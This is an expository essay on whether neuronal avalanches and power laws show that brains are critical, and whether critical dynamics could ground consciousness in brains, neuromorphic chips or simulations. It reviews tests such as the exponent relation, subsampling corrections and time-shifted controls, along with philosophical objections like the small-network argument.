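Touboul and Destexhe (2010), in *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?*, analysed recordings from eight pairs of electrodes in the cortex of awake cats. The electrodes measured the local field potential, a voltage that combines the activity of many nearby cells. Its sharp negative peaks tend to coincide with spikes, so researchers often count the peaks instead. When Touboul and Destexhe counted only large peaks, the distribution of avalanche sizes was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, as a power law is. But they got similar results with positive peaks, which had no relation to firing, and with negative peaks moved to random times.

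When they measured an avalanche's size by the total height of its peaks, an exponential distribution fitted better than a power law under stricter statistical tests. As a check, they ran the same tests on Levina and colleagues' network with synaptic depression, and its avalanches clearly followed a power law. Bonachela and colleagues had found that this network only hovers around its critical point, so even the stricter tests can detect a power law in a network that isn't truly critical.

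Some non-critical systems also pass the stricter tests. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, simulated 2,000 unconnected neurons. The neurons shared a firing rate that drifted randomly and sometimes fell to zero, but otherwise they fired independently. The avalanches had a size exponent of 1.47 and a duration exponent of 1.9, close to the values of 3/2 and 2 for a critical branching process. Avalanches of different durations also had the same average shape after rescaling.

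The duration exponent follows from the shared rate. Let x be the probability that no neuron fires in a given time bin. An avalanche of T bins needs one silent bin, T active bins and another silent bin, which has probability x²(1 − x)^T if the rate changes slowly. With thousands of neurons, a small change in the rate multiplies x by a large factor, so small values of x are common, roughly in proportion to 1/x. Averaging over all values gives, up to a constant,

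∫₀¹ x(1 − x)^T dx = 1/[(T + 1)(T + 2)].

For long avalanches this falls off as 1/T², just as it does in a critical branching process.

The exponent relation seemed to show that the system was not critical. The two exponents predict a growth exponent of 1.9, but the measured value was 1.4, which gives a DCC of 0.5. Touboul and Destexhe therefore proposed using the relation to distinguish critical systems from non-critical ones.

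They later found that it often fails in practice. Recordings contain few long avalanches, so researchers usually fit the exponents only up to a chosen cut-off. In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?* (Destexhe and Touboul, 2021), they followed the procedure of a 2019 study that had found signs of criticality in every preparation it examined, from freely moving mammals to slices of cultured tissue. With many choices of cut-off, the unconnected neurons also satisfied the relation.

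So did a connected network that Touboul and Destexhe had simulated away from any transition, with inhibitory synapses five times as strong as excitatory ones. After a disturbance, it returned to its usual activity within about 2 milliseconds, whereas a critical network would recover slowly.

Beggs (2022) replied in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis* that this type of network does have a critical point. When he removed the random external input, activity faded most slowly when inhibitory synapses were about three times as strong as excitatory ones, and the network's response also carried the most information about a stimulus near that ratio. This answers the charge that the model has no critical point with special advantages, but the power laws that Touboul and Destexhe found are still a false positive because they occurred at other settings.

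### A random walk passes the exponent test

The exponent relation can hold exactly even without a network. One example is a random walk that moves one step up when a fair coin lands heads and one step down when it lands tails. Each excursion above zero can be treated as an avalanche, with the number of tosses as its duration T and the area under the path as its size.

The chance that the walk has not yet returned to zero falls as 1/√T, from about 8% after 100 tosses to 0.8% after 10,000. The chance that an excursion ends at time T is the rate at which this first chance falls, which is proportional to T^(−3/2), so the duration exponent b is 3/2.

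A long excursion typically reaches a height proportional to √T, so its area grows as T × √T, and the growth exponent g is 3/2. To exceed a size s, an excursion has to last for a time proportional to s^(2/3), and the chance of that falls as s^(−1/3). The size exponent a is therefore 4/3. Putting a and b into the exponent relation gives

(b − 1)/(a − 1) = (1/2)/(1/3) = 3/2.

This is exactly the growth exponent, so the DCC is 0.

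Beggs simulated two billion coin tosses and treated excursions of the running total below zero as if they were above it. The exponents were 1.32 for size, 1.49 for duration and 1.50 for growth, which gives a DCC of about 0.03. Yang and colleagues' mice had a DCC of 0.05, so by this measure the coin tosses were closer to criticality than the mice.

The coin satisfies the relation because a random walk is scale-free, meaning that a short excursion looks like a long one after rescaling. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) point out in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* that the relation holds in any scale-free system, critical or not. Beggs adds that a fair coin is itself finely tuned. If heads come up 51% of the time, completed excursions much longer than about 5,000 tosses become exponentially rare. The coin still shows that a low DCC is not enough to infer a network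 of interacting neurons at a critical point.

The coin example also applies to more realistic signals. According to Villegas, di Santo and colleagues (2019), in *Timeseries thresholding and the definition of avalanche size*, a signal that fluctuates symmetrically around an average often behaves like a random walk over short times. The pull back toward the average limits how long an excursion can last, but shorter excursions have the same exponents as in the coin example.

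### How the recording changes the result

Counting only activity above a threshold can break one long avalanche into several short ones. *The effect of thresholding on temporal avalanche statistics* (2008) also illustrates this with a random walk.

A threshold causes another problem if researchers use it to mark where an avalanche starts and ends but measure the avalanche's size from zero. The measured size of an avalanche lasting a time T above a threshold θ then includes an extra area of θT. If the threshold is high, this extra area dominates all but the largest avalanches and makes size proportional to duration. Villegas and colleagues found that the size exponent of a random walk then appears to be 3/2 instead of 4/3, which can make the walk look like a branching process. They blame this mistake for misleading results in several published analyses of neural models.

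The DCC does not catch the error. The table compares the exponents for this case with those of the other systems.

| System | a | b | Predicted g | Actual g | DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Random walk | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Random walk, size measured from zero | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unconnected neurons with a shared rate | 1.47 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
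| Connected network away from criticality | 1.42 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

A growth exponent of 1 is a useful warning sign, and Michieletti and colleagues' nanowire network came close to it.

The type of electrode signal can matter even more than the threshold. Neto, Spitzner and Priesemann (2019), in *A unified picture of neuronal avalanches arises from the understanding of sampling effects*, simulated 160,000 neurons and 64 virtual electrodes, with m set to 0, about 0.9, 0.98 or 0.999. Each electrode recorded either the spikes of the nearest neuron or a field potential from all the neurons around it.

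The avalanche sizes measured from spikes had a different distribution for each m, and followed a power law only at m = 0.999. When measured from field potentials, the sizes followed nearly the same power law, with an exponent of 1.5, in every network except the one with m = 0. Neighbouring electrodes pick up some of the same neurons, so their signals are correlated even if the neurons are not.

With field potentials and 4-millisecond bins, the networks looked supercritical if the electrodes were 0.1 millimetres apart, critical at 0.25 millimetres and subcritical at 0.5 millimetres, almost regardless of m. Widening the bins to 8 milliseconds moved the spacing at which they looked critical to 0.4 millimetres. Beggs and Plenz's method of estimating m had the same error, so its agreement with the avalanche sizes doesn't confirm that a network is critical.

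Beggs and Plenz first detected avalanches in recordings of field potentials. Neto and colleagues could reproduce the size distributions from those recordings with m anywhere from about 0.9 to 0.999. The recordings are therefore good evidence that the neurons influenced one another, but weak evidence that m was close to 1.

Recording only a few neurons, by contrast, lowers the estimate of m. In *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (Wilting and Priesemann, 2016), a simulated network of 10,000 neurons had an m of 0.99. The standard method, which compares only successive time bins, estimated m at 0.37 from 100 neurons, 0.1 from 10 and 0.02 from one. A longer recording would not correct the error, because it comes from the missing neurons.

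Wilting and Priesemann devised the correction, based on longer delays, that Habibollahi and colleagues later used on DishBrain. It gave the right answer even from one neuron, and it worked on a sandpile, which doesn't follow the equations the correction is based on.

They also tested the new method on measles, since m can describe how many people each patient infects. The old and new methods agreed on German case reports, which are nearly complete. When the researchers deleted cases at random, only the new method gave the same answer as before. For 50 neurons in a cat's visual cortex, the new method raised the estimate of m from 0.27 to 0.98.

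This correction is probably the most useful improvement in method. It can still give wrong results when the input changes over time (*Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input*, 2020) or when the network switches between two states, as it does on the larger BrainScaleS-2 chip.

### What controls can rule out

Shuffling data is a good control only if it preserves the feature that might have caused a false positive. Slow fluctuations are one such feature. Two unconnected brain areas whose activity changes slowly can seem correlated in a short recording because it contains few independent ups and downs. In *Robust Scaling in Human Brain Dynamics*, Calvo, Martorell and colleagues (2025) therefore shifted each area's signal by a random amount of time, which keeps the slow fluctuations within each signal but destroys any real relation between areas.

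Calvo and colleagues applied this to brain scans of 136 people at rest, using a measure of how strongly areas drive one another, with a critical value of 1. The average for individual people was 0.98 before shifting and 0.96 after, so the apparent criticality had little to do with interactions. Each scan lasted about 15 minutes and each fluctuation about 15 seconds, which leaves roughly 60 independent fluctuations to estimate the relations among 183 areas. When they pooled everyone's scans, the value was 0.88 before shifting and 0.01 after. The pooled result is much more convincing and suggests a slightly subcritical brain.

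Time-shifting can't rule out a shared input, though, because it would also destroy the avalanches of Touboul and Destexhe's unconnected neurons, which share only a firing rate.

Another control is to check whether the cut-off grows with the size of the system. This is easy in a simulation but hard in a brain, where adding electrodes enlarges the sample but not the network. This check isn't decisive either, because the cut-off also grew with size in Touboul and Destexhe's connected, non-critical network.

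Experiments that disturb the system are more informative. Beggs cites experiments in which a drug that blocks inhibition disrupted the power law in slices of cortex, and activity moved back towards a power law after the researchers washed the drug out. Blocking excitatory synapses also destroyed power laws. If the avalanches came entirely from a shared input, blocking the synapses between neurons should have made little difference. These results are therefore strong evidence against the unconnected model as an explanation of those recordings. They are weaker evidence against a connected network that is not critical, since its avalanches also depend on synapses.

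What researchers measure after the disturbance also matters. In *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*, Simões, Lombardi and colleagues (2025) compared normal cultures with cultures that drugs had made subcritical or supercritical. They fitted models to how often neurons fired together, ignoring the order of events. The models could be used to identify the subcritical cultures, but they showed equally strong signs of criticality in the normal and supercritical ones. Tests that follow activity over time are better at separating normal from supercritical cultures.

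Beggs proposes long-lasting correlations as a further test. In a random walk with independent steps, the typical distance travelled grows as time to the power 0.5. In human scalp recordings, the exponent is between 0.55 and 0.85, which means that later activity remains correlated with past activity. This rules out independent steps, but an external input with long-lasting correlations could produce the same result.

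Sipling and colleagues argue that the power laws have a different explanation: slowly changing resources, such as a neuron's energy or transmitter supply, give the network a memory that can produce long-range correlations across a wide range of conditions instead of at one critical point. In their simulation, power laws persisted while the resource timescale more than tripled, from about 25 to 82. They also suggest that the rats with one closed eye recovered because the slow resources built up again over time, rather than because anything pulled the cortex back to a critical point.

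To test this, they propose using a drug to gradually slow energy production in cultures. Power laws should soon disappear if the culture was at a critical point, but persist if it was in a broad phase. The experiment seems worth doing, but persistence would be hard to interpret. The depressing synapses in Levina and colleagues' model also widen the range of settings that give approximate power laws, because the network keeps adjusting its own coupling.

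### Simple systems that really are critical

Suppose that a system passed all these tests and really was at a critical point. It could still be extremely simple.

In a piece of iron, each atom acts as a small magnet that tends to align with its neighbours, while heat makes it flip at random. Above about 770°C the atoms point in all directions and their effects cancel out, while below it they tend to align. At the transition temperature, aligned patches form at every size. This is an undisputed example of criticality, since physicists developed much of the theory for magnets.

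A critical branching process takes a few lines of code. The program stores one number, the count of active units. At each step it tosses two fair coins for every active unit and replaces the count with the number of heads. Starting from one unit, it produces exactly the avalanches that the theory predicts for a critical point. Bak and colleagues' sandpile, which has a single toppling rule, even reaches its critical point by itself.

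The spread of a disease can also be close to critical. Wilting and Priesemann estimated m at 0.98 for norovirus, a stomach infection, in Germany, and found a median of 0.984 for the cortex of rats, cats and monkeys. The time steps are very different, and the similar values don't show that an epidemic resembles a brain in any other way.

We should expect such coincidences, because few details of a system affect its avalanches near a critical point. We can therefore infer little from the avalanches about what produced them.

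Beggs's version of the criticality hypothesis requires more than avalanches. Interactions between neurons must also make the network better at processing information near the critical point. But evidence for this compares a network with the same network at other settings, and such a comparison can favor the critical point even in a system that has nothing to perceive or remember. A magnet, for example, is most sensitive to a weak magnetic field at its transition temperature.

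Passing every test would therefore show how activity spreads through a system, but not that the system is complex or capable of thought. A theory that infers consciousness from criticality likewise has to explain why activity that spreads this way would indicate consciousness.

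## Whether critical dynamics would be enough for consciousness

Some researchers have tried to explain why critical activity would go with experience. Walter and Hinterberger (2022), in *Self-organized criticality as a framework for consciousness*, found 71 publications on the subject from 1998 to 2021. Only 16 reported human data and 7 animal data, and these studies measured criticality in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. The most explicit recent proposal is ConCrit (short for consciousness and criticality), which Inbal Algom and Oren Shriki set out in *The concrit framework* (2026).

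### What ConCrit claims

Algom and Shriki argue that a brain near a critical point has richer internal representations and is more sensitive to its own state. They also argue that leading theories of consciousness require both. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, broadcasts it across the brain. Near a critical point, a small input can more easily set off such a burst.

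The framework has two forms, which Algom, Nachshoni and colleagues (2026), in *From structure to experience*, distinguish:

- **Weak:** being near criticality makes consciousness more likely or more intense.
- **Strong:** criticality is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

They explain the strong form by adding that any significant change in conscious state must come with a measurable shift in distance from criticality. This condition is weaker than the claim that criticality is sufficient for consciousness. A magnet at its critical temperature meets the condition without being conscious, because it has no conscious state that could change.

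In the same paper, published in October 2026, Algom and colleagues limit ConCrit to biological systems in which researchers can assess consciousness independently, from behaviour or clinical signs. They do not mean it to define every system capable of experience, and they don't claim that criticality is the only route to consciousness. They leave open whether a critical machine could have even minimal experience, and they think that what a system is made of matters as well as its dynamics.

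Even within these limits, the evidence is mixed. Algom and colleagues cite studies in which deep sleep, anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness moved the brain away from criticality, and a few in which psychedelics moved it closer. But the patients with implanted electrodes described earlier were closer to criticality in slow-wave sleep than in REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, and the anaesthetized rats had consistent avalanche exponents at moderate levels of synchrony. If the rats were unconscious and their cortex was critical, criticality isn't sufficient for consciousness even in a brain. Neither result settles the question, because consistent exponents don't prove criticality and a small patch of cortex may behave differently from the rest.

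### The argument from cheap systems

Sufficiency has a more obvious problem outside the brain:

1. If criticality is sufficient for consciousness, every critical system is conscious.
2. A sandpile is critical, and a chip with 32 artificial neurons can come close.
3. Sandpiles and 32-neuron chips are not conscious.
4. Therefore criticality is not sufficient for consciousness.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The chip is a less certain example than the sandpile, but the argument needs only one good example. No finite sandpile is exactly critical, but no brain is either, and larger sandpiles come closer. The third premise is the most open to dispute because, although almost everyone believes it, nobody has tested it or knows how to.

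The argument isn't evidence against the claim that criticality is necessary for consciousness, and it is only weak evidence against the weak form. If being critical multiplied the odds of consciousness by 100, odds of one in a billion for a sandpile would become one in ten million. The weak form could therefore be true and still give us almost no reason to think that a critical machine is conscious.

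Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, used similar reasoning against many theories of consciousness. For each theory, they looked for a very small network that has the feature the theory relies on. Two neurons that excite each other are enough for recurrent processing, three for synchrony, and nine for high complexity by one well-known measure. If such a network isn't conscious, the feature it has isn't sufficient for consciousness. Adding neurons doesn't solve the problem, because a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, is no better a candidate for consciousness than a chain of three.

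This argument applies only partly to criticality, because a handful of neurons can't be critical in the full sense. But this hardly weakens the argument, since large critical systems can be just as simple. A piece of iron at its critical temperature contains far more atoms than a brain has neurons, and the atoms all follow the same rule.

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, made the small-network argument one of four criteria and applied the criteria to 13 theories. Another criterion is that a theory should identify which systems besides awake humans are conscious. They suspect that some theories can't meet both. If a theory defines its mechanism in simple terms, tiny networks have it, and if it ties the mechanism to the human brain, it can't be used to judge other systems. ConCrit has the same problem, because it implies that sandpiles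 are conscious unless its limits are applied, and with those limits it can't be used to determine whether a chip is conscious.

### Limiting the claim or adding to it

The original ConCrit paper already contained a reply to the argument. It claims only that "a system capable of conscious experience" is more likely to be conscious near criticality, which doesn't imply that criticality would make a system conscious if it lacked that capacity.

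This position is reasonable, and it may be all that doctors need to monitor patients under anaesthesia. However, it means that criticality is not sufficient by itself, and it doesn't explain what makes a system capable of experience. Algom and colleagues acknowledge that they use this phrase to limit the framework's scope, not as a formal category. Slices of cortex and cultured neurons are also excluded, even though they are living brain tissue, because nobody can independently check whether they are conscious.

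Another option is to name what consciousness might require besides criticality, such as a model of oneself, living tissue or the need to keep oneself alive. *On the Importance of Being Flexible* leans this way. It suggests that analyses of integrated information and criticality may point to conditions necessary for consciousness, but calls their sufficiency "highly debatable".

Herzog and colleagues warn that such conditions are often only "trivially necessary". Conscious perception takes several hundred milliseconds, and a single neuron can't hold a signal for that long, so the brain obviously needs recurrent connections. Criticality could be necessary in the same trivial way. A brain in which all activity died out immediately, or grew into a seizure, could hardly do anything, conscious or not. Being near m = 1 would then be a requirement for a working brain in general.

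Doerig and colleagues add that the extra ingredients may explain more than the original mechanism. Researchers could look for a conscious and an unconscious state of the same brain that are equally close to criticality. Any other difference between the states would be a better candidate than criticality for explaining why only one is conscious.

### Accepting that simple systems are conscious

The remaining option is to deny the third premise. Panpsychists, who think some form of consciousness is present throughout nature, can accept a conscious sandpile. Algom and colleagues come close to this by combining ConCrit with the philosophy of Spinoza, who held that mind and body are one thing described in two ways. On Spinoza's view, every physical thing has a mental side, which he called its idea. Even a stone has one, though it is too simple for reflective awareness.

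Algom and colleagues define consciousness as any mental aspect of any bodily activity. By this definition a sandpile is conscious, but it would be equally conscious away from its critical point. So criticality doesn't determine whether a system has a mental aspect, only what that aspect is like. Algom and colleagues match three physical properties to three mental ones: entropy to the richness of experience, sensitivity to one's own state to self-monitoring, and scale-free patterns to ideas that reflect the general order of nature. They argue that all three physical properties peak near criticality.

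It isn't clear that this holds for simple systems. The ordinary entropy of a magnet keeps rising as it heats past the critical temperature, because its atoms point in increasingly random directions. By entropy, Algom and colleagues mean something narrower, the variety of structured patterns a system can produce in response to inputs. To apply their definition to a magnet, someone would first have to decide which of its patterns count as structured.

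Doerig and colleagues object that panpsychists have to choose their criterion for consciousness arbitrarily. Experimenters can compare cases where a person does and doesn't see an image, but they have no tiny networks known to be conscious or unconscious to compare. The criticism is fair, but the same lack of evidence is a problem for anyone who is certain that sandpiles feel nothing.

A more serious difficulty is how to count minds. Half of a large sandpile has much the same avalanches as the whole, so if critical avalanches suffice for consciousness, each half should be conscious, and so should each quarter. The visual cortex of the mice described earlier had several overlapping subnetworks near criticality, yet we seem to have one experience at a time. Criticality alone doesn't determine which of these systems has the experience. Herzog and colleagues raise the same problem by asking whether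 two small conscious networks would become one mind or stay two if someone wired them together.

### What integrated information adds

Integrated information theory (IIT) does have such a rule. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, Φ, which measures how much a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do on their own. Where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Defenders of IIT accept that two neurons connected in both directions have a little consciousness. If Φ were highest at critical points, IIT could explain why criticality matters for consciousness.

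Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality*, tested this in 159 simulated networks of five nodes. All the nodes in a network were connected, with random positive strengths. As in a magnet, each node was in state +1 or −1 and tended to agree with the others. A change that raised the network's energy by ΔE happened with probability

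e^(−ΔE/T),

where T is the temperature. The researchers calculated Φ at 200 temperatures.

Φ fluctuated most at the critical temperature, but its value did not peak there, despite the paper's title. Φ could also be high at lower temperatures, where it hardly varied. Popiel and colleagues consider the critical point special because Φ is both large and variable there. But IIT equates the amount of consciousness with the value of Φ, not with how much it fluctuates, so these results don't show that a critical network would be the most conscious.

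Five nodes are also very few for a phase transition. The researchers chose this number because each additional node makes the calculation take more than 50 times as long. For the 32-neuron chip, it would take over 10^46 times as long as for five nodes. Studies of larger systems therefore use substitutes for Φ. In *Criticality as a Determinant of Integrated Information Φ in Human Brain Networks*, Kim and Lee (2019) applied one to a whole-brain model and to scalp recordings from people under anaesthesia. According to Popiel and colleagues, this substitute correlated with criticality in both.

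There is also some indirect evidence from living neurons. Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, stimulated 12 cultures through 32 electrodes. Two hidden signals determined how likely each electrode was to deliver a pulse. Over 100 sessions, the neurons learned to respond differently to the two signals. A proxy for Φ rose early in training, then fell or levelled off.

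To explain this, Mayama and colleagues used a separate mathematical model in which

Φ = ½ Σ λ²/(1 − λ²).

Each λ measures how strongly one pattern of activity sustains itself, and the critical value is 1. A single pattern contributes about 2.1 at λ = 0.9 and 24.6 at λ = 0.99. Integrated information could therefore rise as the connections grow and λ approaches 1, then fall as the responses settle. However, Mayama and colleagues did not fit the model to their data or measure how close the cultures were to criticality, nor did they claim that the cultures were conscious.

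Criticality and integrated information don't always occur together. Vock and Meisel's nine-layer networks tuned themselves to a branching parameter of 1, but signals passed through them in only one direction, so a physical circuit built the same way would have a Φ of zero. According to IIT, then, criticality of that kind is not sufficient for consciousness, and Popiel and colleagues' low-temperature networks suggest that it isn't necessary either.

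### A chip and a simulation with the same avalanches

If a neuromorphic chip and a program on an ordinary computer produce exactly the same avalanches, then according to computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, either both are conscious or neither is. On this view, it makes no difference that the chip's neurons are physical circuits and the program's are numbers in memory.

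Supporters of IIT disagree, because they think consciousness depends on how the physical parts affect one another. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that an ordinary processor moves data between memory and computing units on a fixed schedule, so the transistors that handle one simulated neuron don't directly constrain those that handle another. On a neuromorphic chip, the circuits can influence each other continuously, as neurons do. They therefore think neuromorphic hardware is more likely to have the physical integration that IIT requires.

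The answer is less clear for real hardware, because plasticity on the BrainScaleS-2 chip depends on an ordinary digital processor. Nanowire networks do not depend on such a processor, because the same junctions handle both memory and processing.

Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on biochemistry will reject both the chip and the program. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) compares this possibility to photosynthesis, since even an accurate simulation of a chloroplast makes no sugar. The paper takes no side on whether consciousness is like this, and treats digital hardware as neither ruling out consciousness nor guaranteeing it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a different objection, which would favour the chip: that consciousness requires analog computation, which a digital machine can only emulate.

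Criticality does not seem to favour either the chip or the program. Simulated avalanches, unlike simulated sugar, are real cascades of changes, and their sizes follow a power law. If critical dynamics were sufficient for consciousness, the program should be as conscious as the chip. A defender of the chip could answer that the transistors themselves have to be critical, and that a processor which updates silent and active neurons in the same routine has no avalanches of its own. This view is consistent, but it separates the conscious system from the unconscious one by adding a condition about physical causes.

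It is also hard to see how an experiment could decide between them, since both systems would respond identically to every test. Doerig and colleagues make a similar objection to IIT. Any network with loops has a loop-free equivalent that gives the same outputs, so no behavioural experiment could confirm that only one of them is conscious. Supporters of IIT have disputed this argument, which depends on treating behaviour, including what people report, as the only evidence.

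*Self-organized criticality enables conscious integration through brain-body resonance* (Gamal Eldin, 2026) suggests that a machine may need analog, random and embodied hardware to integrate information as a conscious brain does. The argument rests on scalp recordings from ten people who were watching for target letters. The strength of their brain responses correlated with how synchronized the signals were across electrodes. Removing the signals produced by eye movements reduced the variation shared by the two measures from 19% to 2%. Gamal Eldin concludes that the body helps keep the brain near criticality.

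A simpler explanation is that eye movements produce voltages that reach many electrodes at once, which could increase both the synchrony and the apparent response. Removing them would then remove the correlation, whatever the brain was doing. The evidence for criticality is also weak, because the power law was fitted to only 126 of 37,188 avalanches and an exponential curve fitted about equally well. Everyone was awake throughout, so the study can't separate what consciousness requires from what an awake brain does anyway. Gamal Eldin tested no hardware and describes the predictions about machines as theoretical. For now, the study gives little reason to prefer a chip with critical dynamics to a program with the same dynamics.

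### Criticality in lists of indicators

Researchers who assess machines for consciousness often use lists of indicators drawn from several theories. Chandaria and colleagues give separate lists for different levels of description. At the levels of computation and physical causation, they list the same seven features: integrated information, feedback, a model of the world, a model of oneself, competition for attention, monitoring of one's own thinking, and a model of one's own modelling. For theories that tie consciousness to living organisms, they list six others, including regulation of the body and feelings of good and bad. Criticality is not on any of these lists. They come closest when discussing global workspace theory, where they describe ignition as a kind of phase transition.

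How much an indicator counts depends on which theory one believes. In Chandaria and colleagues' example assessments of current language models, the estimated probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and weights each level. A critical chip would probably produce similar disagreement. It has physical feedback between its neurons, which counts in its favour if consciousness depends on physical causation, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it has a model of itself or of the world.

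Leaving criticality off the lists isn't evidence against ConCrit. Algom and Shriki present criticality as a mechanism that could underlie several existing theories, so a list based on those theories might already capture its effects. If criticality matters only because it helps a system integrate information, an assessor who added it as a separate indicator would count the same evidence twice.

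## Whether it matters that a system tunes itself

Critical dynamics are too easy to produce to be a convincing basis for consciousness on their own. A magnet is critical only while someone holds it at the right temperature, but some chips and perhaps brains bring themselves close to the critical point. Consciousness might depend on this self-tuning as well as on criticality. Sandpiles also tune themselves, so if they feel nothing, self-tuning can't be sufficient for consciousness, though it could still be necessary.

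### Someone still chooses the settings

Self-organized criticality is supposed to need no external adjustment, but even the sandpile fails this test if it means that nobody chose any setting that affects where the system ends up. Dickman, Vespignani and Zapperi, in *Self-organized criticality as an absorbing-state phase transition*, found that a sandpile is critical only if the rate at which grains arrive and the rate at which they vanish inside the pile are both zero. The original rules set both rates to zero, which makes the model critical by definition. *Paths to Self-Organized Criticality* describes the resulting choice in many such models. Either someone has to tune the rate of a local process to zero, or something has to supervise the whole system, for example by adding a grain only when all movement has stopped, though such supervision is odd in a self-organized system.

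The neural and electronic systems also leave something for a designer to choose:

| System | What adjusts itself | What someone else sets | Result of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with short-term depression | Coupling | Fully rested coupling, recovery time | Subcritical, or too many huge avalanches |
| Network with firing-rate homeostasis | Branching parameter m | Target rate, input, speed of homeostasis | Clearly subcritical, or bursting |
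| Small BrainScaleS-2 chip | Synaptic weights | Share of synapses that carry input, constants in the plasticity rule | Subcritical |
| Silver nanowire network | Conductance of junctions | Voltage, wire density | Only small avalanches, or too many very large ones |

Letting the network control these settings tends to leave another setting for the modellers to tune. Kinouchi and colleagues review a model by Hsu and Beggs in which homeostasis adjusts each unit's spontaneous activity as well as its connections, so the network controls part of its own input. The branching parameter reaches 1 when the adjustment of spontaneous activity is about half as strong as the adjustment of connections, and the modellers choose that ratio. A second homeostatic process can also interfere with the first. In an example that Tian and colleagues discuss, changes in the neurons' firing thresholds keep cancelling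 the homeostasis of their synapses.

*Self-Organized Supercriticality and Oscillations in Networks of Stochastic Spiking Neurons* (2017) reduces the self-tuning rule to one free parameter, the time a neuron's gain takes to recover after a spike. That time still has to be finite, so the network ends up slightly supercritical, as Brochini and colleagues' network does.

### How precise the choice has to be

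The usual reply is that these settings need only fall within a broad range. Suppose an engineer wants avalanches to average 100 spikes, which requires m = 0.99. If the engineer sets the connections by hand and makes them 1% too weak, the average falls to about 50 spikes. If they are 1% too strong, it rises to 10,000, and if they are 2% too strong, the network is supercritical. With firing-rate homeostasis, the average is the target rate divided by the input. The engineer still has to choose the target, but setting it 1% too high raises the average only to 101 spikes.

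Kinouchi and colleagues quote a criterion for self-organization from Hernandez-Urbina and Herrmann, who themselves concede that they fine-tuned the configuration of their own network, since "nothing comes out of nothing". The argument that a broad range of settings will work is weaker for the nanowires. In Hochstetter and colleagues' simulations, a voltage only 5% above the threshold spoiled the power law, so the experimenters had replaced one setting that needed fine-tuning with another.

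Evolution could have selected a brain's target rates and the speed of its plasticity, even though nobody chose them. *Self-organization without conservation* recommends looking for an adaptive or evolutionary explanation if truly critical avalanches are the norm in cortex, because simple self-organization would not account for them. Evolution acts from outside an individual brain, much as an engineer acts from outside a chip. So if self-tuning matters for consciousness, the reason can't be that nothing outside the brain shaped its settings.

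### A network and its frozen twin

Two homeostatic networks could have the same wiring, synaptic strengths and, at this moment, activity. One keeps adjusting its synapses, while someone has just switched off the adjustment in the other. In both networks, m = 0.99 and neurons fire once a second on average.

The self-tuning network and the frozen one behave almost identically at first, because with the rule that Zierenberg and colleagues used and 100 connections per neuron, a spike changes the neuron's incoming connections by only about 0.01%. But if damage weakens every synapse by 10%, m drops to 0.89 in both networks, the firing rate falls to about 0.09 spikes a second and the average avalanche shrinks to 9 spikes. The self-tuning network gradually recovers, while the frozen one does not.

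If consciousness depends only on present activity, the twins are alike until something disturbs them. A good argument supports this view. Conscious perception takes several hundred milliseconds, and in that time slow plasticity has hardly any effect on which neurons fire. If consciousness required this plasticity, switching it off in a person would immediately end all experience. But the neurons that control speech would carry on as before, so the person would go on describing experiences that had stopped.

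The argument that self-tuning matters to consciousness starts from a machine that replays a recording of the network's spikes. The machine's activity is the same as the network's, but adding a spike changes nothing that follows, because no spike in a recording causes another. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* excludes such recordings by requiring that a system's variables constrain one another and that this organization show in how the system responds to intervention. Anyone who accepts this requirement agrees that consciousness depends on more than present activity. The self-tuning network and its twin also respond differently to intervention, since only the self-tuning one recovers from damage, so they might differ in consciousness.

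However, unlike a recording, the frozen twin responds to an extra spike almost exactly as the self-tuning network does. Their responses differ only when a change lasts long enough for homeostasis to act. Whether this difference matters depends on whether synaptic strengths count as variables. If they do, freezing them removes part of the system's organization. If they are fixed background, the twins have the same organization. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* leaves such choices to evidence and does not specify which organization is relevant to consciousness. The fast responses seem more likely to be relevant than homeostasis, because they can affect an experience while it lasts.

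Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, gives a reason to favour the network that keeps changing. Researchers infer consciousness from what a system does. If a theory implies different conclusions about two systems that behave identically, it will conflict with that evidence. If its conclusions depend only on behaviour, no experiment could refute it. Hoel argues that theories based on continual learning avoid this dilemma, because an unchanging system can't reproduce the behaviour of one that learns. He mainly targets language models with fixed weights, but the argument also counts against consciousness in a frozen network.

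Hoel's argument about continual learning gives less support to homeostasis. Hoel suggests that every experience may have to leave a trace, and in a homeostatic network every spike does change some synapses. But the homeostatic rule responds only to how often a neuron fires, regardless of the cause, and returns that rate to its previous level. This is a very limited kind of learning, and Hoel presents even full continual learning as necessary for consciousness, not sufficient.

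### When self-tuning is part of the activity

The twins stay alike for so long because homeostasis is slow, which is also why such a network can pass the switch-off test. Its self-tuning is mostly a matter of how it got its synaptic strengths. An engineer who copied those strengths into a new network would get the same dynamics without that history.

A network that relies on short-term depression to tune itself almost certainly fails the test, because the tuning is part of its present activity. Even someone who cares only about present activity would soon have to treat the network differently from a copy with its tuning frozen.

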